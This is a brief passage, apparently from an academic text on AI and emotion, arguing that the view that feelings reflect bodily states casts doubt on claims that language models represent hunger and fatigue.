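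Man and Damasio argue that feelings express the condition of a living body. People who agree have a further reason for doubt, because Sofroniew and colleagues presume that language models also represent hunger and fatigue, although language models don't need food or sleep.
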